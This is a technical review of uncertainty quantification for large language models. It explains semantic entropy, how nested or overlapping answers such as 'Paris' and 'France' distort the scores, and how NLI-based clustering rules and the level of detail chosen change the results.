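# Measuring model uncertainty when candidate answers are nested or overlap

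## How uncertainty is measured from sampled answers, and where nested answers cause trouble

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Its false sentences are as fluent as its true ones, so a reader cannot tell from the wording how much to rely on an answer. Uncertainty quantification tries to express that reliability as a number. One common approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree.

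Measuring disagreement requires deciding which answers count as different. Most scores treat two answers as either equivalent or competing, but many pairs are neither. If a model gives someone's birthplace as "Paris" on one run and "France" on the next, the second answer is vaguer, and both may be true. These answers are nested, because "Paris" entails "France" (if the first is true, the second must be too) but "France" does not entail "Paris". The usual score counts this pair as a disagreement.

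### Why one samples several answers

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. When asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. Anyone who saw only one of those answers would have had no warning that the model also gave the other. Farquhar and colleagues use the term confabulations for wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Confabulations are the kind of hallucination, or fluent output that is false or unfounded, that repeated sampling can expose.

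Uncertainty can also be measured with less computation, from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of a single answer. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a case in which this fails. A very small model answered a multiple-choice question with "D", which was wrong, at a token entropy of zero, which indicates complete certainty. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C. The single answer and the five samples presumably came from different settings, because a letter with a probability close to one would hardly ever give way to three other letters in five draws. Even so, sampling revealed a spread of answers that the token probabilities of the single answer did not.

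Shannon entropy is the usual measure of how spread out probability is across outcomes. It is the sum of −p ln p over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats.

Entropy over the raw answer strings misleads because one answer can take many forms. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) shows this with the question "What is the capital of France?". Suppose the model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, the same as if the second string were "Rome". If the two forms of "Paris" are counted as one answer with probability 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) still uses string entropy for short factual answers,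 but notes as a limitation that the measure may overstate the spread for models that paraphrase a lot.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to remove this effect of wording, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature*. The calculation has four steps.

1. Sample M answers to the same question. Both papers settled on ten for most of their experiments.
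2. Group the answers into semantic clusters. Two answers belong together if each entails the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers within each cluster, which gives a probability p(c) for each meaning c.
4. Take the entropy over the clusters: SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

The second step requires a way to test for entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used a natural language inference (NLI) model, a comparatively small language model that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues also tried general-purpose language models and chose GPT-3.5 for their main experiments. In either case, the model is given the question along with the answers. The word "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

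The third step has two forms. In the probability-weighted form, an answer's weight is the probability the model gave to its whole sequence of tokens, and p(c) is the cluster's total weight divided by the total weight of all the sampled answers. Long sequences have small probabilities because each probability is a product of many factors below one, so Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the answer's length. The resulting weights are no longer true probabilities, but dividing by their total makes them sum to one.

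The counting form does not require access to the model's probabilities. It defines p(c) as the number of answers in the cluster divided by M, so a cluster with four of ten answers gets 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues call this form discrete semantic entropy and found that it performed about as well as the weighted form. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls it "cluster-assignment entropy".

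The counting form underestimates entropy because ten samples tend to miss the rarer meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the weighted entropy of 100 samples, used as a stand-in for the true value, and found that it was too low on average at the usual sample sizes. The paper corrects for this by estimating how many meanings the sample has missed, partly from the number of clusters that hold a single answer. Nested answers interfere with that correction too. A lone "Europe" among several cities forms a cluster of one and is counted as evidence of further unseen meanings, although it is only a vaguer version of an answer already in the sample.

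### Five relations between two answers

Two-way entailment sorts every pair of answers into "same" or "different". The resulting groups are well defined only if the relation is symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls this the strongest assumption that any type of semantic score makes about how answers relate. Sameness of meaning satisfies it, at least in principle, but is only one of five relations between two answers that matter for uncertainty.

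| Relation | Example | Entailment | Can both be true? | Semantic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Capital of France: "Paris", "It's Paris" | Both ways | Yes | One |
| Nested | Birthplace: "Paris", "France" | One way | Yes | Two |
| Overlapping | Who was he: "a painter", "a Frenchman" | Neither way | Yes | Two |
| Judged unrelated | Birthplace: "the Marais", "Paris", where the judge lacks the fact that the Marais is a district of Paris | None found | Judge finds no conflict | Two |
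| Contradictory | Birthplace: "Paris", "Lyon" | Neither way | No | Two |

Four of these are matters of logic. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) defines them by what holds in every situation that fits the question. Two answers are equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. One answer implies another if the second is true whenever the first is. Two answers are incompatible if no situation makes both true. The relation between two answers therefore depends partly on the question. "Paris" and "Lyon" are incompatible as answers to "Where was she born?", but both can be true as answers to "Where has she lived?"

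"Judged unrelated" is a different kind of category because it describes the judge's verdict, which may be wrong. An NLI model returns "neutral" in both directions for "a painter" and "a Frenchman", which is correct, but it may do the same for "the Marais" and "Paris", which are nested. The label alone does not distinguish the two cases.

Semantic entropy groups equivalent answers together and treats all others as distinct, as the last column shows. Two answers that differ only in level of detail therefore add to the score in the same way as two that contradict each other.

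### The birthplace example

The effect is easy to compute for an invented sample of ten answers to the question "Where was the composer born?", in which Paris appears four times, France three times, Lyon twice and Europe once. The entropies below are in nats and were calculated for this report unless a source is named.

No two of these four answers entail each other in both directions, so each forms its own cluster. The clusters have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their terms in the sum are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.28. The maximum for four clusters is ln 4, or 1.39, so this sample scores close to maximal disagreement.

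Replacing "France" with "Marseille" and "Europe" with "Lille" gives a sample that names four different cities, at most one of which can be right. Replacing only "Lyon" in the original sample with "Île-de-France", the region around Paris, gives ten answers that are all true if the composer was born in Paris. The entropy is 1.28 for all three samples because the formula uses only the sizes of the clusters, which are the same in each.

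A hallucination detector that flags or withholds answers above some entropy threshold will raise a false alarm when correct answers vary in detail. Farquhar and colleagues give an example. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered "1 October 1998", and the reference answer was "in 1998". Of the three sampled answers they print, two gave the full date and one gave only the year. The clustering put the year in a separate group, so semantic entropy wrongly predicted a confabulation. Plain entropy, which semantic entropy is meant to improve on, classified the answer correctly. Farquhar and colleagues blame overly sensitive clustering and say the difference between day and year was probably irrelevant here, though it could matter in other contexts.

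*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor et al., 2026) uses a similar pair in its running example, which asks for whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial". After rescaling, "george vi" has probability 0.625, and "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii" have 0.125 each. The semantic entropy is 1.07 with the two Elizabeth answers counted separately, and would be 0.90 if they were merged. Nesting adds modestly to the entropy of a sample that also contains real disagreement, which is probably more typical than a sample of ten answers that are all true.

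It is harder to say how often nesting occurs. Dong and colleagues counted the questions for which an NLI model found at least one one-way entailment among the sampled answers. Averaged over eight language models, the share ranged from 64 per cent on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA to 93 per cent on SQuAD, which asks about Wikipedia passages. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a single nested pair is enough for a question to count, and two paraphrases look nested if the NLI model misses the entailment in one direction. Still, the shares are high enough that nesting is probably not rare.

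### The opposite risk

Merging answers whenever they are compatible can hide real doubt. "France" is compatible with both "Paris" and "Lyon", so if every compatible pair goes into the same cluster, all ten birthplace answers end up together and the entropy is zero. Yet six of the ten answers name a city, and those six are split four to two, which gives an entropy of 0.64 over them alone. The three BSkyB answers, split two to one between the full date and the year, also have an entropy of 0.64, but they differ only in whether they include the day and month. A rule that removes the entropy caused by missing detail can easily remove the entropy caused by conflicting answers too.

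For claims drawn from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule of this sort, counting two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They adopted it because their NLI model missed some true entailments, and it worked well on their data. With the birthplace sample, the rule's effect would depend on which answer the program used to represent a cluster. "Lyon" would join a cluster represented by "France", which it entails, but not one represented by "Paris", which it contradicts.

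The right grouping can be unclear, as the medical study *Calibrated?* (2026) shows. Its clustering prompt tells a language model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Answers that recommend two different drugs of the same class fit both instructions. If the model groups them together, the semantic entropy no longer reflects any uncertainty about which of the two drugs to give. *Calibrated?* acknowledges that several groupings may be valid, depending on the level of abstraction, and holds that semantic entropy does not need a uniquely correct one. That may be acceptable for exploratory work, but it is harder to accept when someone will act on the score, because the same answers can yield high or low entropy depending on an unrecorded choice about how to group them.

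Any check on the clustering runs into the same difficulty. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two errors, splitting one answer into several clusters and merging different answers into one, and cites audits that found clustering to be about 94 per cent accurate on short factual questions. But an auditor must decide how much detail a question calls for before counting the separation of "1998" from "1 October 1998" as an error.

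### How researchers judge a score

Three measures recur in this literature.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, a well-calibrated system is right on four in five of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent. Entropy is not a probability, so researchers have to convert it to a scale from 0 to 1 before they can check its calibration.

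AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, is the average accuracy of the answers a system keeps as it rejects a growing share of its most uncertain ones. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of measure AURAC and note that it depends more on the model's overall accuracy than AUROC does.

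Semantic entropy does well by these standards, though far from perfectly. Over 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without clustering. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which have long since been surpassed, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the absolute values. Semantic entropy does much worse where errors are consistent, because a model that repeats the same misconception on every run produces no disagreement to measure. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58.

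Uncertainty scores are too low when the model repeats the same errors and too high when correct answers are nested. In the version of the birthplace sample where all ten answers are true, the entropy is 1.28. If the model answers another question with two wrong cities, five times each, the entropy is only 0.69, so the correct answer ranks as more uncertain than the wrong one. Every such pair lowers the AUROC, and a system that rejects its most uncertain answers first will reject the correct answer before the wrong one.

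## Choosing the level of detail at which to measure uncertainty

How uncertain the model is about the composer's birthplace depends on whether the user wants to know the city or the country. Semantic entropy treats "Paris" and "France" as competing answers. This is reasonable if the user wants the city, since they learn little from "France", but not if they only want the country, since "Paris", "Lyon" and "France" then all give the same answer.

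### A question fixes what counts as an answer

*Computing Entropies With Nested Sampling* (Brewer, 2017) describes entropy as the degree to which a question about the precise value of a quantity remains unresolved. On this reading, entropy is always defined relative to a question, so the same samples can have a different entropy when the question changes.

In 1984, the philosophers of language Groenendijk and Stokhof gave an exact account of questions, in which a question divides the set of all the ways the world might be into groups of possibilities that share an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, the complete answers exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so they form a partition. The partition for "In which city was the composer born?" has one cell for each city. "France" is only a partial answer, the union of the cells for all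 French cities.

Semantic clusters need not form a partition of this kind. Each of the ten samples falls into exactly one of the clusters "Paris", "France", "Lyon" and "Europe", but the answers overlap, because "Paris", "France" and "Europe" are all true if the composer was born in Paris. The entropy of 1.28 therefore measures how hard it is to predict the model's next answer, not how much doubt remains about the birthplace.

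Partitions can be finer or coarser. In the partition theory, one question entails another if every complete answer to the first settles the second. *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* gives the example of "Who is going to the party?", which entails "Is John going to the party?" Similarly, "On what day was she born?" entails "In what year was she born?", because each day falls in only one year.

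Some questions need only an approximate value. Brewer calls these precisional questions. Suppose x is a whole number from 1 to 10 and the user wants it to within 1 either way. "1, 2 or 3" would settle the matter, and so would "2, 3 or 4", so the acceptable answers overlap and do not form a partition. Brewer computes the entropy by adding −P ln P for each run of three neighbouring numbers and subtracting the same term for each overlap between one run and the next. If half of a model's samples are 5 and half are 6, the ordinary entropy is 0.69, but the entropy to within 1 is zero, because "4, 5 or 6" covers them all. If half are 1 and half are 10, both entropies are 0.69. (These figures, and the others below without a named source, are this reference's own arithmetic.)

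A coarser question isn't always useful. In another of Brewer's examples, someone learns the last digit of a number x between one and a billion. This rules out nine tenths of the possibilities, but if the digit is 9, x could still be 9 or 999,999,999. Similarly, asking for the day of the month on which a person was born is coarser than asking for their full date of birth, but the answer doesn't help someone who wants to know the person's age.

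### The birth date example

Suppose a model gives ten answers to "When was she born?": 22 March 1958 four times, 19 May 1958 three times, 15 August 1958 twice and 3 June 1961 once. The entropy over days is 1.28, the same as for the birthplace sample, which has the same counts. Over years, the probabilities are 0.9 for 1958 and 0.1 for 1961, so the entropy is only 0.33.

The chain rule of entropy connects the two figures. Since the day determines the year,

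H(day) = H(year) + H(day | year).

The last term is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the day that remains once the year is known. If the year is 1958, the three possible dates have probabilities 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, with an entropy of 1.06. If it is 1961, only one date is possible, so the entropy is zero. The average of these two entropies, weighted by the years' probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.95. Adding the entropy of the year, 0.33, gives the total of 1.28.

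About three quarters of the entropy therefore comes from uncertainty about the day within the year. The model is fairly sure of the year but unsure of the day, and the total of 1.28 does not show this. If the four dates had fallen in four different years, the entropy over days would still be 1.28, and the entropy over years would also be 1.28.

None of the ten samples is "1958", but nine of them entail it. A method that measures agreement only among the answers as the model worded them will miss the answer that has the most support.

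Questions often don't specify a level of detail. A "when" question can be answered with a day, a year or a century, and a mismatch between levels caused the false alarm in the BSkyB example. Such mismatches may be common. *Granuscore* (2026), which introduces a measure of sentence granularity, compared six language models on four question-answering benchmarks and found consistent differences in granularity between the questions, the reference answers and the models' outputs.

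### Questions with several right answers

If a model asked to name a Greek island replies Crete four times, Naxos three times, Corfu twice and Rhodes once, the entropy is again 1.28, and every answer is right. Replacing "Rhodes" with "Sicily" introduces an error but leaves the entropy unchanged.

The answers to a request to name a Greek island do not form a partition, because "Crete" and "Naxos" both satisfy it in full. Ciardelli (2017), in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, defends inquisitive semantics, a more general theory in which the meaning of a question is whatever information would resolve it. The resolving answers may overlap, and partitions are a special case. When measuring uncertainty, it helps to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each answer, such as whether Naxos is a Greek island. Doubt about that question is a reason for caution, but the spread across islands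 is not.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why entropy cannot make this distinction. Let p be the model's distribution over answers and p* the true one. They split the total uncertainty into two parts:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The first part, aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread among the right answers. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is the distance between the model's distribution and the true one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If only one answer is right, the first part is zero and the second is −ln of the probability the model assigns to that answer. High entropy then guarantees a large error, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot put much of it on the right answer.

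When a question can have several right answers, the guarantee no longer holds. For any distribution p over K answers, the true distribution could equal p, in which case the model has made no error. But if the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability under p, that probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least ln K. Any score computed from p alone is the same in both cases.

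Tomov and colleagues then tested how well semantic entropy ranks questions by epistemic uncertainty, where a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Across six models, it scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, where they assume a single right answer, but only between 0.52 and 0.59 on a set of questions with several right answers. These low scores depend on how the true distribution was estimated, which was from how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. A model that always answers "Crete" would therefore count as badly wrong for leaving out Naxos, even though its answer would satisfy a user who wanted one island.

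*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda et al., 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to what users care about. It used 539 sets of three matched questions, with one question that has a single right answer, one that accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one that is too vague to answer. It judged 16 uncertainty methods by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if rejecting uncertain answers works no better than rejecting at random and 1 if it works perfectly. Averaged over five models, the ratio for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on the single-answer questions to 0.429 on those with several right answers. The ratio fell on average for all 16 methods, though for two of the models some methods did slightly better. A limited test on the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same decline.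 The scores are therefore much less useful on questions with several right answers, but they still help.

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that entropy and consistency between samples still estimate a model's uncertainty effectively when a question has several right answers. The task may explain the difference, since, as Tomov and colleagues point out, the model had to give all the right answers at once. Only one set of answers is complete and correct, so two lists containing different answers cannot both be fully correct.

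### Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question has several readings, each with its own answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that can answer correctly for both films may give different names in different samples, even though it has all the information it needs. A model that can answer for only one film will give the same name each time, and its low entropy won't reflect the possibility that the user meant the other film.

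Ambiguity can therefore raise or lower an uncertainty score. Goloburda and colleagues found that it mostly lowered scores. The models almost never asked for clarification, settled on one reading and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that six uncertainty scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. They also found that giving the error predictor information about which questions were ambiguous improved some scores by more than ten points on the prediction rejection ratio. The problem extends to TriviaQA, where about 16 per cent of questions are ambiguous. Semantic entropy is also a weak indicator of ambiguity. On AmbigQA, a set built around ambiguous questions, it identified the ambiguous ones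 with an AUROC of 0.54 for one Llama model, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that used the model's internal activations.

A more direct check is to clarify the question and sample again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarification greatly reduced disagreement where ambiguity was the cause and had little effect where the model lacked knowledge. CircleClar, a method by Tang and colleagues, uses clarifications to find which readings of a question a model can answer. It asks the model several times for all plausible answers, has it write a clarified question for each, and keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again when asked the clarified question. The number of answers kept helps determine whether the model should answer, ask the user or abstain.

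CircleClar assumes that someone has already decided which differences between answers matter for the task. Without that decision, "In what year was she born?" and "On what day was she born?" would look like two readings of "When was she born?", and a system might ask the user to choose between "1958" and "22 March 1958" even though the second answers both questions.

### Why people choose one level over another

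Moving to a coarser partition of the answers never increases entropy, which falls to zero when the only answer left is "she was born at some time". A system that picked the level with the lowest entropy would therefore give uninformative answers like this one. People are also tempted to be vague to avoid being wrong, and philosophers have tried to explain why they resist.

Isaac Levi proposed in 1967 that a belief has more epistemic utility if it is true and if it is more informative. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) restates his formula for the expected value of an answer as P − qc/n, where P is the answer's probability, n is the number of cells in the question, c is the number of cells the answer leaves open, and q is a "boldness" between 0 and 1. Keeping a cell open adds its probability to P and subtracts q/n, so the best answer includes every cell whose probability exceeds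 q/n.

Dorst and Mandelkern apply the idea to guesses, whose quality depends on the question as well as the probabilities. In their example, Latif will choose between four law schools, and the probabilities are 38 per cent for Yale, 30 for Harvard, 20 for Stanford and 12 for NYU. If the question is which school he will choose, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses, but "not Yale" is odd, although it is more probable than "Yale". If the question is "Will he go to Yale?", the natural guess is "no".

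Levi's formula never selects "Yale" alone here, because Harvard's 30 per cent exceeds q/n even at full boldness. Dorst and Mandelkern use a different one, in which the expected value of a guess is

P × J^s,

where s is the share of the cells that the guess rules out and J, at least 1, is how much the guesser values information. When J is below 1.67, the best guess is that Latif will go to one of the four. As J rises, the best guess narrows to three schools, then to two at 2.80, and to "Yale" at 10.25. The theory thus allows reasonable people to choose different levels, and they do. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes an experiment in which people guessed a colour from a box of balls. With six, three, two and one ball of four colours, about half the participants named one colour and half named two.

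The main objection, from Skipper in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, is that the same J balances accuracy and specificity differently depending on the number of cells. At J = 4, "heads" and "heads or tails" are equally good guesses about a fair coin, but for a fair die, guessing four numbers is better than guessing one or all six. Skipper argues that there should be a neutral attitude to risk under which all these guesses are equally good, as they would be for a bettor whose winnings rise in proportion to the odds.

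In the birth date example, the choice of cells determines how large J must be for the formula to rank "22 March 1958" above "1958". If the only cells are the four sampled days, J must exceed about 5. If every day from 1951 to 1970 is a cell and the unsampled days have negligible probability, J must exceed about 12 million, because both answers rule out at least 95 per cent of the days. Payoffs like those in Skipper's bets reverse the result. The day would pay 365 times as much as the year if true, and its expected payoff would be about 160 times as large.

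Others explain the pattern differently. *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (Quillien et al., 2025) treats a guess as a compressed summary of a whole probability distribution, and *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) keeps the trade-off but drops epistemic utility. This disagreement is a reason not to let a formula choose the level of detail when measuring a model's uncertainty. The number of cells doesn't show whether the user is filling in a passport application, which needs the day, or a library catalogue, which needs only the year.

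### A procedure

1. Name the level of detail the user needs.
2. Assign each sampled answer to a cell at that level, and set aside any answer too vague to fit one.
3. Compute the entropy over the answers that fit, and report how many did not.
4. Do the same at the next coarser level and report the result beside the first.

| Example | Level | Answers that fit | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | Day | 10 of 10 | 1.28 |
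| Birth date | Month and year | 10 of 10 | 1.28 |
| Birth date | Year | 10 of 10 | 0.33 |
| Birthplace | City | 6 of 10 | 0.64 |
| Birthplace | Country | 9 of 10 | 0 |

The next coarser level should be one that some user would accept as an answer. The four dates here fall in four different months, so measuring by month adds nothing, and the year is the better level to report alongside the day. The number of answers specific enough for a level also matters. The model may have replied "France" on some runs because it was unsure of the city, in which case 0.64 understates the uncertainty at the city level.

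A user who asked for the day can see from the two figures that the year is much better supported. Whether the system should then reply "1958" or give no date depends on how much harm a wrong day would cause.

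## Working out how sampled answers relate to each other

To count answers by city or by year, a program must identify which specific answers fall under which broader ones. A person can easily see that Paris is in France, but a program that scores thousands of questions needs a model to detect these relations. Most methods use a natural language inference (NLI) model, whose labels (entailment, neutral or contradiction) determine which answers count as the same. The model's errors therefore carry over into every score computed from those labels.

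### From a pair of answers to a relation

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Put the question in front of each answer, so that "Paris" becomes "Where was the composer born? Paris".
2. Give two of these texts to the NLI model and record its label.
3. Swap the two texts and run the model again.
4. Read the relation off the two labels.
5. Group the answers into clusters by a fixed rule.

Kuhn and colleagues used a DeBERTa model trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Dong and colleagues asked the language model to reply in "a single brief but complete sentence", which can be tested for entailment without adding the question.

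Three possible labels in each of two directions give six combinations, if the order of the answers doesn't matter. The table shows what each combination means and whether the two common rules merge the answers. The strict rule merges two answers only if each entails the other. The lenient rule requires entailment in at least one direction and no contradiction in either.

| Labels in the two directions | Relation | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
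|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment | Equivalent | Merge | Merge |
| Entailment, neutral | Nested | Separate | Merge |
| Neutral, neutral | Overlapping, or judged unrelated | Separate | Separate |
| Contradiction, contradiction | Contradictory | Separate | Separate |
| Contradiction, neutral | None: at least one label is wrong | Separate | Separate |
| Contradiction, entailment | None: at least one label is wrong | Separate | Separate |

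The last two rows are logically impossible, because if "Paris" excludes "Lyon", then "Lyon" excludes "Paris". NLI models still produce such pairs, so a program needs a rule for handling them. Dong and colleagues treat a contradiction in either direction as a conflict.

Comparing ten different answers takes 90 runs of the NLI model, two for each of the 45 pairs. Kuhn and colleagues reduce this number by comparing each new answer only with the first member of each existing cluster. This is safe if sameness of meaning is transitive, because an answer that matches one member then matches them all.

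### Which rule the methods use

Kuhn and colleagues used the strict rule, which requires mutual entailment, and McCabe and colleagues followed them. UQLM, a software library documented in CVS Health's *Semantic Sets Confidence*, uses the same rule. Farquhar and colleagues applied the lenient rule to claims from biographies.

Another library, LM-Polygraph, uses a third rule to count the distinct meanings in a sample. According to *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.num_sem_sets*, it ignores the neutral label and links two answers if entailment scores higher than contradiction in both directions. For nested answers, the result can depend on very small probabilities. "France" neither entails nor excludes "Paris", so a good NLI model might give the neutral label a probability of 0.94. If the remaining 0.06 splits into 0.04 for entailment and 0.02 for contradiction, that direction passes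 the test. If those two figures are swapped, the answers are not linked.

One program may put "Paris" and "France" in the same semantic cluster while another separates them, so anyone comparing their cluster counts needs to know the rule each one uses to group answers.

### Why lenient clusters depend on the order of the answers

Programs usually form clusters greedily. They take the answers one at a time, compare each with the first member of every existing cluster, and add it to the first cluster that matches. If none matches, the answer starts a new cluster.

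Under the strict rule, the birthplace sample (Paris four times, France three, Lyon twice, Europe once) always forms four clusters, with an entropy of 1.28. Under the lenient rule, the entropy depends on which answer comes first. (The entropies and worked examples in this section are this reference's own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

| First answer | Clusters under the lenient rule | Entropy (nats) |
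|---|---|---|
| France or Europe | All ten answers together | 0 |
| Paris | Paris, France and Europe (8); Lyon (2) | 0.50 |
| Lyon | Lyon, France and Europe (6); Paris (4) | 0.67 |

If "France" or "Europe" comes first, the program compares each city only with that answer, so it never finds that "Paris" and "Lyon" conflict.

Sampling produces the answers in random order. The first answer is "France" or "Europe" in 40% of runs, "Paris" in 40% and "Lyon" in 20%, and the entropy averages 0.33 across runs. When "France" or "Europe" comes first, the entropy is zero, which indicates complete agreement, even though the sample includes both "Paris" and "Lyon".

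This happens because the lenient relation is not transitive. "Paris" matches "France" and "France" matches "Lyon", but "Paris" and "Lyon" exclude each other, so no division into separate clusters can fit all three facts. LM-Polygraph's code compares every pair and treats each group connected by its own links as one cluster. This method removes the dependence on order, but under the lenient rule it would always join the two cities through "France". Processing the most frequent answer first would also give a reproducible result, here 0.50, but only by adding the three "France" answers to the Paris cluster. The sample doesn't support that choice, since "France" fits Lyon equally well.

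The clusters produced by the strict rule can also depend on the order of the answers if the NLI model makes mistakes. Suppose the model labels "just outside Paris" as equivalent to both "in a suburb of Paris" and "near Paris", but does not label those two as equivalent to each other. The three answers form one cluster if "just outside Paris" comes first, and two clusters if either of the others does. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but report that it caused no noticeable problem because the equivalences in their data usually looked clear-cut.

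### Keeping the links between clusters

Strict clusters, which contain only equivalent answers, keep "Paris" and "Lyon" apart but discard the information that both entail "France". A program can keep that information by storing each one-way entailment as a link from the more specific cluster to the more general one.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues do this with an algorithm that merges cycles. A cycle is a chain of entailments that leads back to the answer it started from, and the shortest is a pair of answers that entail each other. If all the entailments in a cycle hold, its answers must be equivalent.

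1. Record for every ordered pair of answers whether the first entails the second.
2. Treat each answer as its own cluster.
3. Search for a cycle and merge two of the clusters in it.
4. Give the merged cluster only those links to and from other clusters that both of its parts had.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no cycles remain, then store the remaining links.

The birthplace sample has no cycles, so the four clusters stay separate. The algorithm stores five links: Paris to France, Paris to Europe, Lyon to France, Lyon to Europe, and France to Europe. The order of the answers does not affect the result.

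Step 4 guards against wrong merges. In the suburb example, once the algorithm has merged "just outside Paris" with "near Paris", it drops the link to "in a suburb of Paris", because only one of the two merged answers had that link, so the three can never end up in one cluster. Which two merge still depends on which cycle the search finds first.

The same step can also remove true links. Suppose a sample contains "22 March 1958", "March 22, 1958" and "1958", and the NLI model recognises every entailment except the one from the second date to the year. Merging the two dates then removes the first date's link to "1958", so one missed entailment makes the year look unrelated to the date.

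Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues compared their clusters with ordinary semantic clusters by counting two kinds of inconsistent pair: answers in the same cluster that the NLI model did not label equivalent, and answers in different clusters that it did. The table gives the average number of such pairs.

| Model | Clustering | Same cluster, not equivalent | Different clusters, equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
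| Llama-2-7b | Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Llama-2-7b | Cycle merging | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| Falcon-40b-instruct | Ordinary | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Falcon-40b-instruct | Cycle merging | 0.004 | 0.028 |

Cycle merging reduced wrong merges by about two thirds in both models. For Llama, it also split more equivalent pairs, so the total number of inconsistencies rose slightly, from 0.030 to 0.032. All of these counts are small, partly because the experiments sampled only five short answers per question. Ordinary clustering was already almost consistent with the NLI model's labels, so the main benefit of the method is the links. Its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of answers instead of the square, but this hardly matters for five or ten answers.

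### How reliable the NLI labels are

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two datasets and compared the labels with the two-way test's results. The test was right for 92.7 per cent of samples on TriviaQA and about 95 per cent on CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage. Accuracy fell to 61 per cent in a check of 100 cases at a sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes the model's choice of words much more random. Many of those answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, with no clear meaning to compare.

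We can learn little about nested answers from these figures, because the labels recorded only whether two answers meant the same. For "Paris" and "France", the correct label was "different". The test would have counted the NLI model as right whether it found a one-way entailment, found no relation or wrongly reported a contradiction. The strict rule separates the answers in all three cases, but a method that uses the relations between answers would treat the three cases very differently.

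Dong and colleagues, whose method does use the links, checked whether the NLI model's labels were consistent with one another. In 4,863 chains where the model confidently predicted that A entails B and that B entails C, it also predicted that A entails C 97.0 per cent of the time. They also swapped the two answers in 5,339 pairs that the model had labelled contradictory. The model gave the same label to 92.8 per cent of the swapped pairs, so about 380 pairs were labelled contradictory in one direction only.

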